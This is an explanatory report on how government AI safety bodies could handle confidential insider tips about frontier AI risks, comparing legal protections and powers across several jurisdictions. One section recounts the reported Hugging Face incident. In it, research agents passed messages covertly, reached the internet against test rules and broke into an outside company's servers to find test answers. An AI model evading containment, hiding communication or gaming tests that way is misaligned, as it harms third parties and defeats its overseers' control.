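# How a government AI safety body should handle a confidential tip from an insider

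## What an insider tip is and why AI safety bodies need a plan for one

An insider tip is information about a possible danger or breach, given in confidence by someone who works or has worked for the company concerned. That person is the source, even if the recipient never learns their name. An AI safety body is any government institute, office or regulator whose job is to assess or limit risks from advanced AI. Banks, drug makers and nuclear plants employ people who notice things inspectors miss, and their regulators have had years to work out how to handle those people's reports. AI companies employ such people too, but the authorities that might hear from them are new.

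The tips that matter most to such a body concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the top tier of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. The set of frontier models changes quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer models have since overtaken both.

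Before a company releases a frontier model, and often during training, its staff run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model can help with serious harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking networks. The testers want to know the worst the model can do, so they may switch off protections that would apply to customers. For example, OpenAI (2026) ran a hacking benchmark without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity by its models.

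Internal deployment is a company's use of a model among its own staff and systems, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, restrict the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider this too narrow, because a model can do sensitive work inside a company while customers also use it. They define the term by the model's task instead, such as AI research or making training data. The difference matters little to someone reading a tip, because under either definition staff can watch the model at work and outsiders cannot.

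### Why insiders see the danger first

When a company releases an AI model, users complain about it, and researchers and journalists examine it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model deployed only internally produces no such signals, so a government cannot reliably tell which systems a company is running, what they can do, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. Internal versions are often riskier. Companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development, before anyone outside the company could try it.

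Governments get some information about what happens inside AI companies. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. But the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent way to verify them. By contrast, nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must show regulators their trial protocols before testing begins.

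That leaves the employees. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), makes the strongest version of the claim, that employees are much better able to detect AI risks than a regulator would be. AIWI supports insiders who speak up, and it relies more on argument than on measurement here. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 partly support the claim.

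### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and in many of these they were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent left a note for others in an internal store of software packages on 12 May, and that an agent used the same store to reach the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May.

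A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the package store. The people who rebuilt it did not know about the improvised message board, and testing then resumed. By 11 July agents were running their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The test was a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models had broken in. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

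OpenAI's staff therefore had their first evidence about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but they did not fully understand it. The on-call staff, who were far closer to the systems than any official, looked at suspicious activity in June and let the test run. In hindsight, OpenAI thinks some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response. An official who received a tip in late May would have read only about odd files in a package store.

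Even if an engineer on that team had foreseen what happened in July, they could have reported only two facts: an agent had got onto the internet against the rules of its test, and agents were leaving messages where they should have had no means of contact. Anyone with the logs could have checked both. The rest would have been a forecast that agents with their safeguards off might one day attack an outside company, which nobody could have checked in the logs.

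The engineer would also have struggled to name an offence. Much whistleblowing law is designed for reports that a rule has been broken, such as falsified accounts, and here it was doubtful that a rule existed. Even in late August, a congressman was trying to get wording about containment into a bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Lawyers were also unsure how existing law applied to the break-in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether US computer-crime law reaches a company whose model acted with no direct human instruction, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-crime law. New technology often does things that the law does not yet clearly cover. LawAI, a legal think tank, gives the example of the file-sharing service Napster, whose practices were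 not clearly illegal when it started in 1999.

The engineer would have needed a lawful recipient, meaning an authority to which the law protects people for reporting. SB 53 names the state's Attorney General and any federal authority, as well as certain people inside the company. It also allows staff responsible for safety incidents to report a danger that breaks no law. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must carry a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The July intrusion fell far below that threshold, so even an engineer who had predicted it exactly would have had to argue that the next one might hit a hospital or a power grid.

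It is also unclear what the recipient would have done. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider almost the same case, in which an employee sees the Hugging Face breach coming and tells a government body. They could not say whether current law would protect that employee. State attorneys general did act in August, but by then OpenAI had published its own account. Alabama's office sent the company a subpoena, and others asked it to preserve documents.

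### Public warnings and confidential tips

AI insiders have been speaking up for some years, mostly in public. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to disparage it, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) said that confidentiality agreements kept the signatories silent and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help, because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks they feared "are not yet regulated". Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

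The letter's signers demanded that staff be free to speak, and they also asked for a process by which staff could take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, with anonymity that the employee could verify. They accepted that once such a process existed, staff should use it before going public. On their account, people go public partly because they have no confidential route that works.

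*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists one of the signers, William Saunders, among the witnesses at a US Senate hearing on insiders' views that September. The pattern shifted after that, and AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. These disclosures differ from insider tips only in who received them. They are specific, and someone with access could check them. AIWI worked from published sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them, so its collection is better evidence of what insiders report than of whether they are right. It also doesn't measure how many insiders went to a government instead, since a tip that stays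 confidential leaves no public record.

The best-known case is a public warning, of the older kind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 (Hajdari, 2026). He explained in a series of posts on X that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) puts the posts' reach at more than 100 million people overnight. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that on 5 October he told the New York City Council he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of these systems. Public warnings can have large effects. Within days of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that development needed to slow down.

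But it contained little for an investigator to check. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. A legislature can respond to that worry with a hearing or a bill. When a tip is about one test result, somebody needs to find out quietly and soon whether the result exists.

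The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, invited employees of the companies to come forward before the hearing "either on the record or confidentially", according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. An office that makes such an offer needs to decide beforehand who opens the message, who else may read it, and what happens if it is urgent.

### An invented example: Company A

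The following case is invented. An engineer at Company A writes anonymously to an AI safety body. The engineer says the company tested whether its new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, got a worrying result, and left it out of the safety report. The company is using the model internally and is due to release it publicly in ten days. Eight people at the company had access to the full result, and three of them had objected internally. The engineer attaches two screenshots and no other files.

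There may be an innocent explanation, such as a faulty run or a clean result in a later test on the finished model. If Company A is a large developer under SB 53, a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk would break the law, so the engineer may be reporting a breach as well as a danger. But two screenshots are unlikely to settle whether omitting one result makes a report misleading, and the body cannot rerun the test from them. It could ask the company, but if it reveals that it knows the result, Company A will realize that the leak probably began with one of eight people and will suspect the three objectors first, whether or not any of them wrote. It could wait for better evidence, but it would lose some of the ten days, and staff would keep using the model in the meantime.

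A body that begins to design its procedure on the morning this message arrives will make most of these choices by accident. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries and concluded that programmes work better when people can report anonymously and when the office has adequate staff and money. Their cases run from 1978 to 2020, before any of the events above. They are a reason to have an office ready, and weaker evidence about how that office should handle a biological-weapons test it has never seen. The Company A tip has to pass through these steps:

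1. Receiving the tip and triage, which means sorting tips by urgency, severity and credibility to decide which to check first and how.
2. Protecting the source, from the first reply onwards.
3. Checking the technical claim.
4. Getting evidence from the company.
5. Sharing the tip with other authorities that have powers or knowledge the body lacks.
6. Acting on the findings and answering the source.

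## What existing AI bodies may do with a tip

Before any of these steps can begin, the engineer at Company A has to choose which body to tell. The choice depends on whether a body is a lawful recipient, so that the law protects someone who reports to it, and whether it has a confidential channel. It also depends on whether the body can compel a company to do anything, such as hand over a test result, and on whom the body answers to, since those people may learn of the tip too.

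Of the existing AI bodies, the European Union's AI Office has the best answers about what it may do with a tip. The British and American institutes, which work most closely with the AI companies, can promise very little to a source.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. On its website, AISI describes its work as testing leading models before and after release, informing policymakers, and researching ways to make AI safer. The description does not include taking reports from company staff.

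AISI cannot demand anything either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The paper credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release under this arrangement. Pursuing a tip would strain that goodwill. If AISI asked Company A about the missing biological-weapons result, the company could decline to answer, and it could also be slower to offer its next model for testing. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so AISI's directors would have to weigh one tip against all their future tests at that company. There is no public sign that they have ever held back for this reason, but they have an incentive to, and an authority with a legal right to the documents would have much less of one.

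On the first question, British law is generous in one respect. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can report a danger to someone's health or safety without showing that anybody broke a rule. The Company A engineer, if employed in Britain, would not need to name an offence. (An engineer in San Francisco would normally have no claim before a British tribunal.)

A worker who goes outside the company has the simplest claim to protection if they tell a "prescribed person", the British term for a lawful recipient. According to the government's guide *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the Secretary of State designates these bodies by order, and each can receive disclosures about matters within its remit. However, the official list, *Whistleblowing*, did not include AISI when the government updated it on 26 November 2025. The list has dozens of entries, under headings from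 broadcasting to utilities, but no heading for AI.

Several bodies on the list could cover part of the subject. Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes reports about online services that fall under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner takes reports about data protection. The Health and Safety Executive is probably the closest fit for Company A, because its entry covers dangers to the public arising from people's activities at work. A generous reading would include building a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, but workplace-safety inspectors would then have to interpret a dangerous-capability test. A worker may also go to a legal adviser or an MP.

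Someone who writes to AISI anyway has to rely on the stricter rules for wider disclosures. The guide's examples include a worker who has already told the employer substantially the same thing, and a failure of an "exceptionally serious nature", a phrase the law leaves tribunals to interpret. They also include a case where no prescribed person exists and the worker reasonably believes the employer would destroy or conceal the evidence. Three of the eight people who saw Company A's full result had objected internally, so they would have the easiest claim to protection, but the company would also suspect them first. The other five would have to argue one of the remaining grounds, and would learn at a tribunal, after losing their jobs, whether it applied.

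Ministers could fix this part quickly by making AISI a prescribed person through a statutory instrument, without a new Act of Parliament. The Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, became a prescribed person through an instrument laid before Parliament on 1 May 2026, as described in its *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*. The same change for AISI would protect the source but give AISI no power over the company.

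AISI's place in government has also changed. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government was breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. On 30 November, AISI's website still named the old department in the footer of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). A source who checked that page to learn which minister's staff might read a tip would have found the wrong department.

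The letter also shows how short the new reporting line is. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the letter as a briefing on the growing risks and says the Prime Minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The short line could help an urgent tip quickly reach people who are able to telephone a chief executive.

It also brings a tip close to people with other aims. The July reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's AI strategy and promote growth. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung also advises the Taskforce on security. Before entering government, Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior AISI staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can judge a technical claim well, but an OpenAI engineer might reasonably wonder whether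 a former colleague will open the message.

People also move from government to AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, asked how Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and remain chair of a public research funder. AISI would need a rule about who may read a tip and a way for staff with ties to the company concerned to stand aside, although none of this suggests that anyone has leaked one.

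### The ten gaps in Britain's framework

On 13 October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of MPs why they had left over safety. Representatives of four AI companies then answered their evidence, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes, and AISI appeared on the last panel of the day. Five weeks later came the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI safety:

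1. no definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds
2. no statutory powers to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over internal deployment, training and containment
5. no required evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
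9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

At least six of these gaps apply to the Company A tip. AISI could not demand the model (the second gap) or have someone independent verify the safety report (the third). It could not limit the company's internal use of the model in the meantime (the fourth), insist on seeing evidence before release (the fifth), or postpone the release (the seventh). The engineer's protection would be uncertain throughout (the tenth). Closing only the tenth gap would probably bring AISI more tips without making it any more able to act on them.

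The committee calls AISI's work invaluable, but warns that while companies cooperate only by choice, AISI may not see a new model before the public does or hear about incidents, and a company need not act when AISI disagrees with it about safety. A good tip would lead to that kind of disagreement, and AISI could not make the company act.

The committee can recommend but cannot legislate, and the government has committed itself to little so far. In September the AI minister told the committee's chair that the government was still examining how its institutions and rules should respond, and was considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, would require serious attacks on essential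 services and their suppliers to be reported within 24 hours. It would not require a company to report a worrying result from its own laboratory.

### CAISSI and the White House Accord

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It assesses models under voluntary arrangements and cannot order a company to hand one over. It has no publicly known dedicated channel for insiders.

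The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, federal protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most AI-safety warnings fall outside them. An engineer who writes to CAISSI therefore depends on the law of the state where they work for protection.

The reporting line is the least settled part. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account comes from two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP that findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the President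 could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISSI's informal contact with the White House is worrying for a source. When a CAISSI scientist mentions a tip on a call, there may be no record of the conversation and no rule about who hears of it next. Britain has also moved its institute, AISI, to the centre of government, but it announced the move, so a source can at least find out which office AISI now belongs to.

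Turnover in CAISSI's leadership adds to the problem. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. A source who wrote in the spring and asked for news in the autumn would have dealt with a different person. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so the source could not check them for signs that the tip had led to anything.

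The White House has its own voluntary agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Trump said it required "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, the administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor compliance. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

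A voluntary accord cannot make any office a lawful recipient of tips or protect an employee from being fired. It may well give more people something to report, since the auditors will see material that few outsiders have seen. American law does not clearly protect these auditors, nor would one of the bills before Congress.

### California and New York

CAISI is presumably one of the federal authorities that may receive protected disclosures under California's SB 53, so an engineer in California may have protection for writing to it that no federal statute gives.

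SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has a high threshold, which the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

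Company A's engineer is better placed under this definition than an engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in. Help with a biological weapon is the first item on the list, and it is easy to imagine such a weapon causing more than 50 casualties. If the engineer works on risk, the remaining question would be whether the danger is specific and substantial. An engineer from another team who saw the result would have to rely on California's older whistleblower statute, which protects only disclosures about violations of law (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). That engineer would have to present the omission as a misleading statement under SB 53 and treat the danger itself as secondary.

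SB 53 also splits the work between the state's Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office must run a reporting mechanism that members of the public can use too, but the Act's whistleblower provisions do not list the Office as a recipient. An employee who tells the Office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lose the Act's protection. A careful source would write to the Attorney General, or to both offices.

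The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) count if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The remaining category requires no death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A worrying test result fits none of these categories, so Company A would not have to report it to the Office as an incident. The Office would probably learn of it only from the company's quarterly risk summary or from an insider.

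California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is small beside such companies' revenues. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law; otherwise, anyone could request them. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports with identities removed. Large developers must offer their risk staff an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on each report, but SB 53 sets no comparable deadline for the Attorney General. Unlike CAISSI's director, the Attorney General is elected and answers to California's voters.

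New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

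The amended Act contains no whistleblower provisions of its own, but New York needs them less than other states do. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of broken laws. Its labour law covers reports to a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and sets no minimum level of deaths or damage. Public bodies include federal agencies as well as state ones. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger and a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence. An engineer who has never complained internally would want advice before relying on either exception.

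### The bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give the whole country a standard close to New York's. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. Lawful recipients would include the federal Attorney General, regulatory and law-enforcement agencies, and members of Congress. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away, and an employee who was fired for reporting and won the case could get the job back with double the lost pay.

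Bullock and Arnold illustrate the need for it with a case much like Company A. A routine safety test shows that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find some broad criminal law to use after a disaster. Until then, it is doubtful that the company has done anything illegal, so it is also doubtful that an employee fired for telling the government would have any remedy.

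They also explain why the bill protects reports to officials or within the company, but not reports to the press or watchdog groups. Companies have a real interest in keeping trade secrets, and a law that protected every disclosure could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Very speculative fears would probably fail the bill's "substantial and specific" test. That limit would leave many public warnings unprotected, but it would have little effect on the kind of tip an AI safety body can check.

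Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it. The most serious in Company A's case is that the bill protects a report about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so the source would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Company A could argue that running a second test or holding a meeting was an appropriate response. The phrase is new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to need years to settle what it means. They would delete it and keep the older "substantial and specific danger" wording, which decades of case law have interpreted. That seems right, because an engineer often knows what a test found but not what the executives did about it.

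The bill also has a gap for people who test models without working for the developer. An evaluator often works for a separate organisation, which may have only an unpaid partnership with the AI company. On a plain reading, this evaluator is neither the company's employee nor its contractor, so the bill gives them no protection against it. Staff of the auditing firms that the White House Accord calls for could be in the same position. The history of an earlier law suggests that courts and agencies might well read the bill this narrowly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law.

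The bill also leaves out breaches of state law. An employee who reported only that a company had broken SB 53 would have no federal claim under it, even though most of the law written specifically for frontier models is state law.

CAISSI neither makes nor enforces binding rules, so it is not obviously a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". A source who wrote only to CAISSI, the federal body that best understands model testing, might have to argue about whether it counts as one. Congress could remove the doubt by naming CAISSI in the bill. Even then, the bill would only forbid retaliation, and would not require CAISSI to open a channel, reply to a source, or investigate.

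Congress is considering several versions of these ideas. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. In August Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *The Washington Sun* reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing additions to the defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than Grassley's. The FRONTIER Act was still open to changes in late August, when a congressman wanted to add the wording about containment. An AI safety body designing its procedure now should assume that none of these protections exists yet.

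### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. According to the Commission, people with a professional connection to such a provider can use it to report in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among possible users, and mentions certified encryption and restricted access to reports within the Office.

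The inbox could make a large difference to the Company A tip. Two screenshots don't prove much, so the body should next ask the engineer which version of the model the company tested, when, and whether anyone repeated the test, which it couldn't do if it had only an anonymous letter. The evidence that the inbox keeps sources safe is weaker, since it consists of the Commission's description of its own arrangements.

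The AI Office can also compel companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

Legal protection for sources came later than the tool. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Before then, Pingen explains, a source relied mainly on confidentiality, unless the report also concerned a subject that EU law already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The Directive now requires member states to forbid retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, which would include many of the evaluators that Grassley's bill leaves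 out.

The Directive addresses member states, and the national authorities they designate must normally acknowledge an external report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The Directive does not bind the AI Office, which belongs to the Commission, but the Office has voluntarily announced a similar timetable. It confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether the case is within its competence, and gives feedback within three months, or exceptionally six.

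The Directive protects people who report to EU institutions and offices on the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. A company in Germany that dismissed an engineer for using the tool would be accountable under German law, even though no directive obliges the AI Office to reply to the engineer by a deadline.

The difference could matter if the AI Office were slow. Under the Directive, a source who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit may go public and still be protected. It is less clear whether the same rule applies when the AI Office misses a limit it set for itself. Sources who reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public can go public without waiting.

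Neither timetable was designed for a release in ten days. Fourteen working days is almost three weeks, so the AI Office could keep its promise and still not tell the engineer that it was competent to handle the case until a week after the model's release. These are outer limits and the staff may well move faster, but a body that expects tips about imminent releases needs a separate, faster route for them.

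An insider's protection also depends on what they report. The tool accepts reports of breaches of the AI Act and of "harmful practices", but the legal protection covers only breaches. The Directive includes breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to defeat the purpose of a rule, so Company A's engineer need not wait for the release. If the model is powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk, the Act requires its provider to evaluate it and reduce any risks found, and leaving out a bad result looks like a failure to do so. A breach is harder to show for research models, because the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a warning about them in June might not have described a breach.

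The protection is weaker still for people who work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco with a professional connection to a provider can use the tool, but the ban on retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries and would be of doubtful use against a dismissal in California. Much of the frontier AI workforce is in the same position.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge. Developers of the most computationally demanding systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. If the minister suspects a breach of the main duties, or receives a report of one, officials can demand material from the company or inspect its premises. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

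Korean law thus makes a report a ground for opening an investigation, which SB 53 does not do. The ministry would not first have to gather enough of its own evidence to justify a formal demand. The penalty for disobeying an order is much smaller by comparison, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to fine companies for at least the Act's first year. Korea's general law on public-interest whistleblowers protects sources, but it covers only breaches of the statutes listed in its annex, so a source would need to check whether the AI Basic Act is listed. Korea's AI safety institute does research and has none of the ministry's powers.

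### The bodies compared

The table applies the four questions to each body. "None known" means that no dedicated channel for insiders is publicly known.

| Body | Lawful recipient? | Confidential channel? | Can it compel? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not on the official list of November 2025 | None known | No | Cabinet Office |
| US CAISSI | Only through state law, such as SB 53 | None known | No | Commerce Department and, ABC News reports, informally a White House office |
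| California Attorney General | Yes, for risk staff; for others, only for breaches of law | SB 53 requires none, but exempts reports from public-records requests | Can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Voters |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Not under SB 53; general law covers reports of breaches | Incident-reporting mechanism open to the public | Receives mandatory incident reports; the Attorney General enforces | Governor |
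| New York's new AI office | Yes, under general labour law, usually after telling the employer | None known | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027; the Attorney General enforces | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, anonymous and two-way | Yes: documents, model evaluations, fines, restrictions | European Commission |
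| Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Depends on the annex to the general whistleblower law | None known for AI | Yes: documents, inspections, orders, small fines | Korean government |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No; the law protects reports to authorities that can act on the offence | None known | No; a 2025 law lets the government investigate and advise, without penalties | Its host, a government technology agency |
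| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No; criminal law protects employees who report offences to the police | None known | No | Federal industry department |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No; there is no general whistleblower law | None known | No | Its host university and the government bodies that fund it |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | No; company law protects reports to the corporate regulator, including about dangers to the public | None known | No | Federal industry department |

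## How financial regulators handle tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US stock and bond markets, has most of what the existing AI bodies lack: a form for tips, an office that sorts them, investigators who can obtain subpoenas, and money to reward sources. It built much of this after December 2008, when Bernard Madoff confessed to a fraud that one man had been reporting to the SEC for eight years.

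### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Harry Markopolos worked with options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price) at a Boston investment firm, which asked him to match Madoff's results. Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit the losses. Markopolos could not reproduce the returns, which were far too steady for that strategy. Too few of the options existed to protect the sums Madoff apparently managed.

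In May 2000 Markopolos took this analysis to the SEC's Boston office. He argued that Madoff was either making the money in some undisclosed way or running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, described the agency's response in a 2009 report. The Boston office did nothing with the first complaint. In 2001 it forwarded a fuller version to the New York office, where staff decided not to investigate one day after receiving it. In late 2005 Markopolos sent a third version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. Boston staff took it seriously, and the New York office opened an investigation.

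A lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation did most of the work on this one. The team had little experience of Ponzi schemes and did not understand the argument about options. It also distrusted Markopolos, who was neither an employee nor an investor and might have been after a reward. The investigators spent much of their time on the smaller question of whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser.

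SEC investigators could have uncovered Madoff's fraud without understanding options. In May 2006 he gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of who holds American shares. He later told the Inspector General that he expected to be caught as a result. But nobody asked the depository what was in the account. On one day in January 2005, a single client fund's statements listed about $2.5 billion of large-company shares, while the depository's records for Madoff's whole firm showed less than $18 million.

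The SEC closed the case without finding the fraud. Other SEC staff had also looked at Madoff's business over the years in response to other complaints. At one point the SEC's Washington and New York offices were examining him at the same time and did not know it until Madoff told them.

Markopolos never worked for Madoff, so he was not a source in the sense used here. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers and found only two who were certainly outsiders, including Markopolos. An insider might have brought documents instead of calculations, but a body with no specialist to read tips could make the same mistake with either.

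### From the web form to the subpoena

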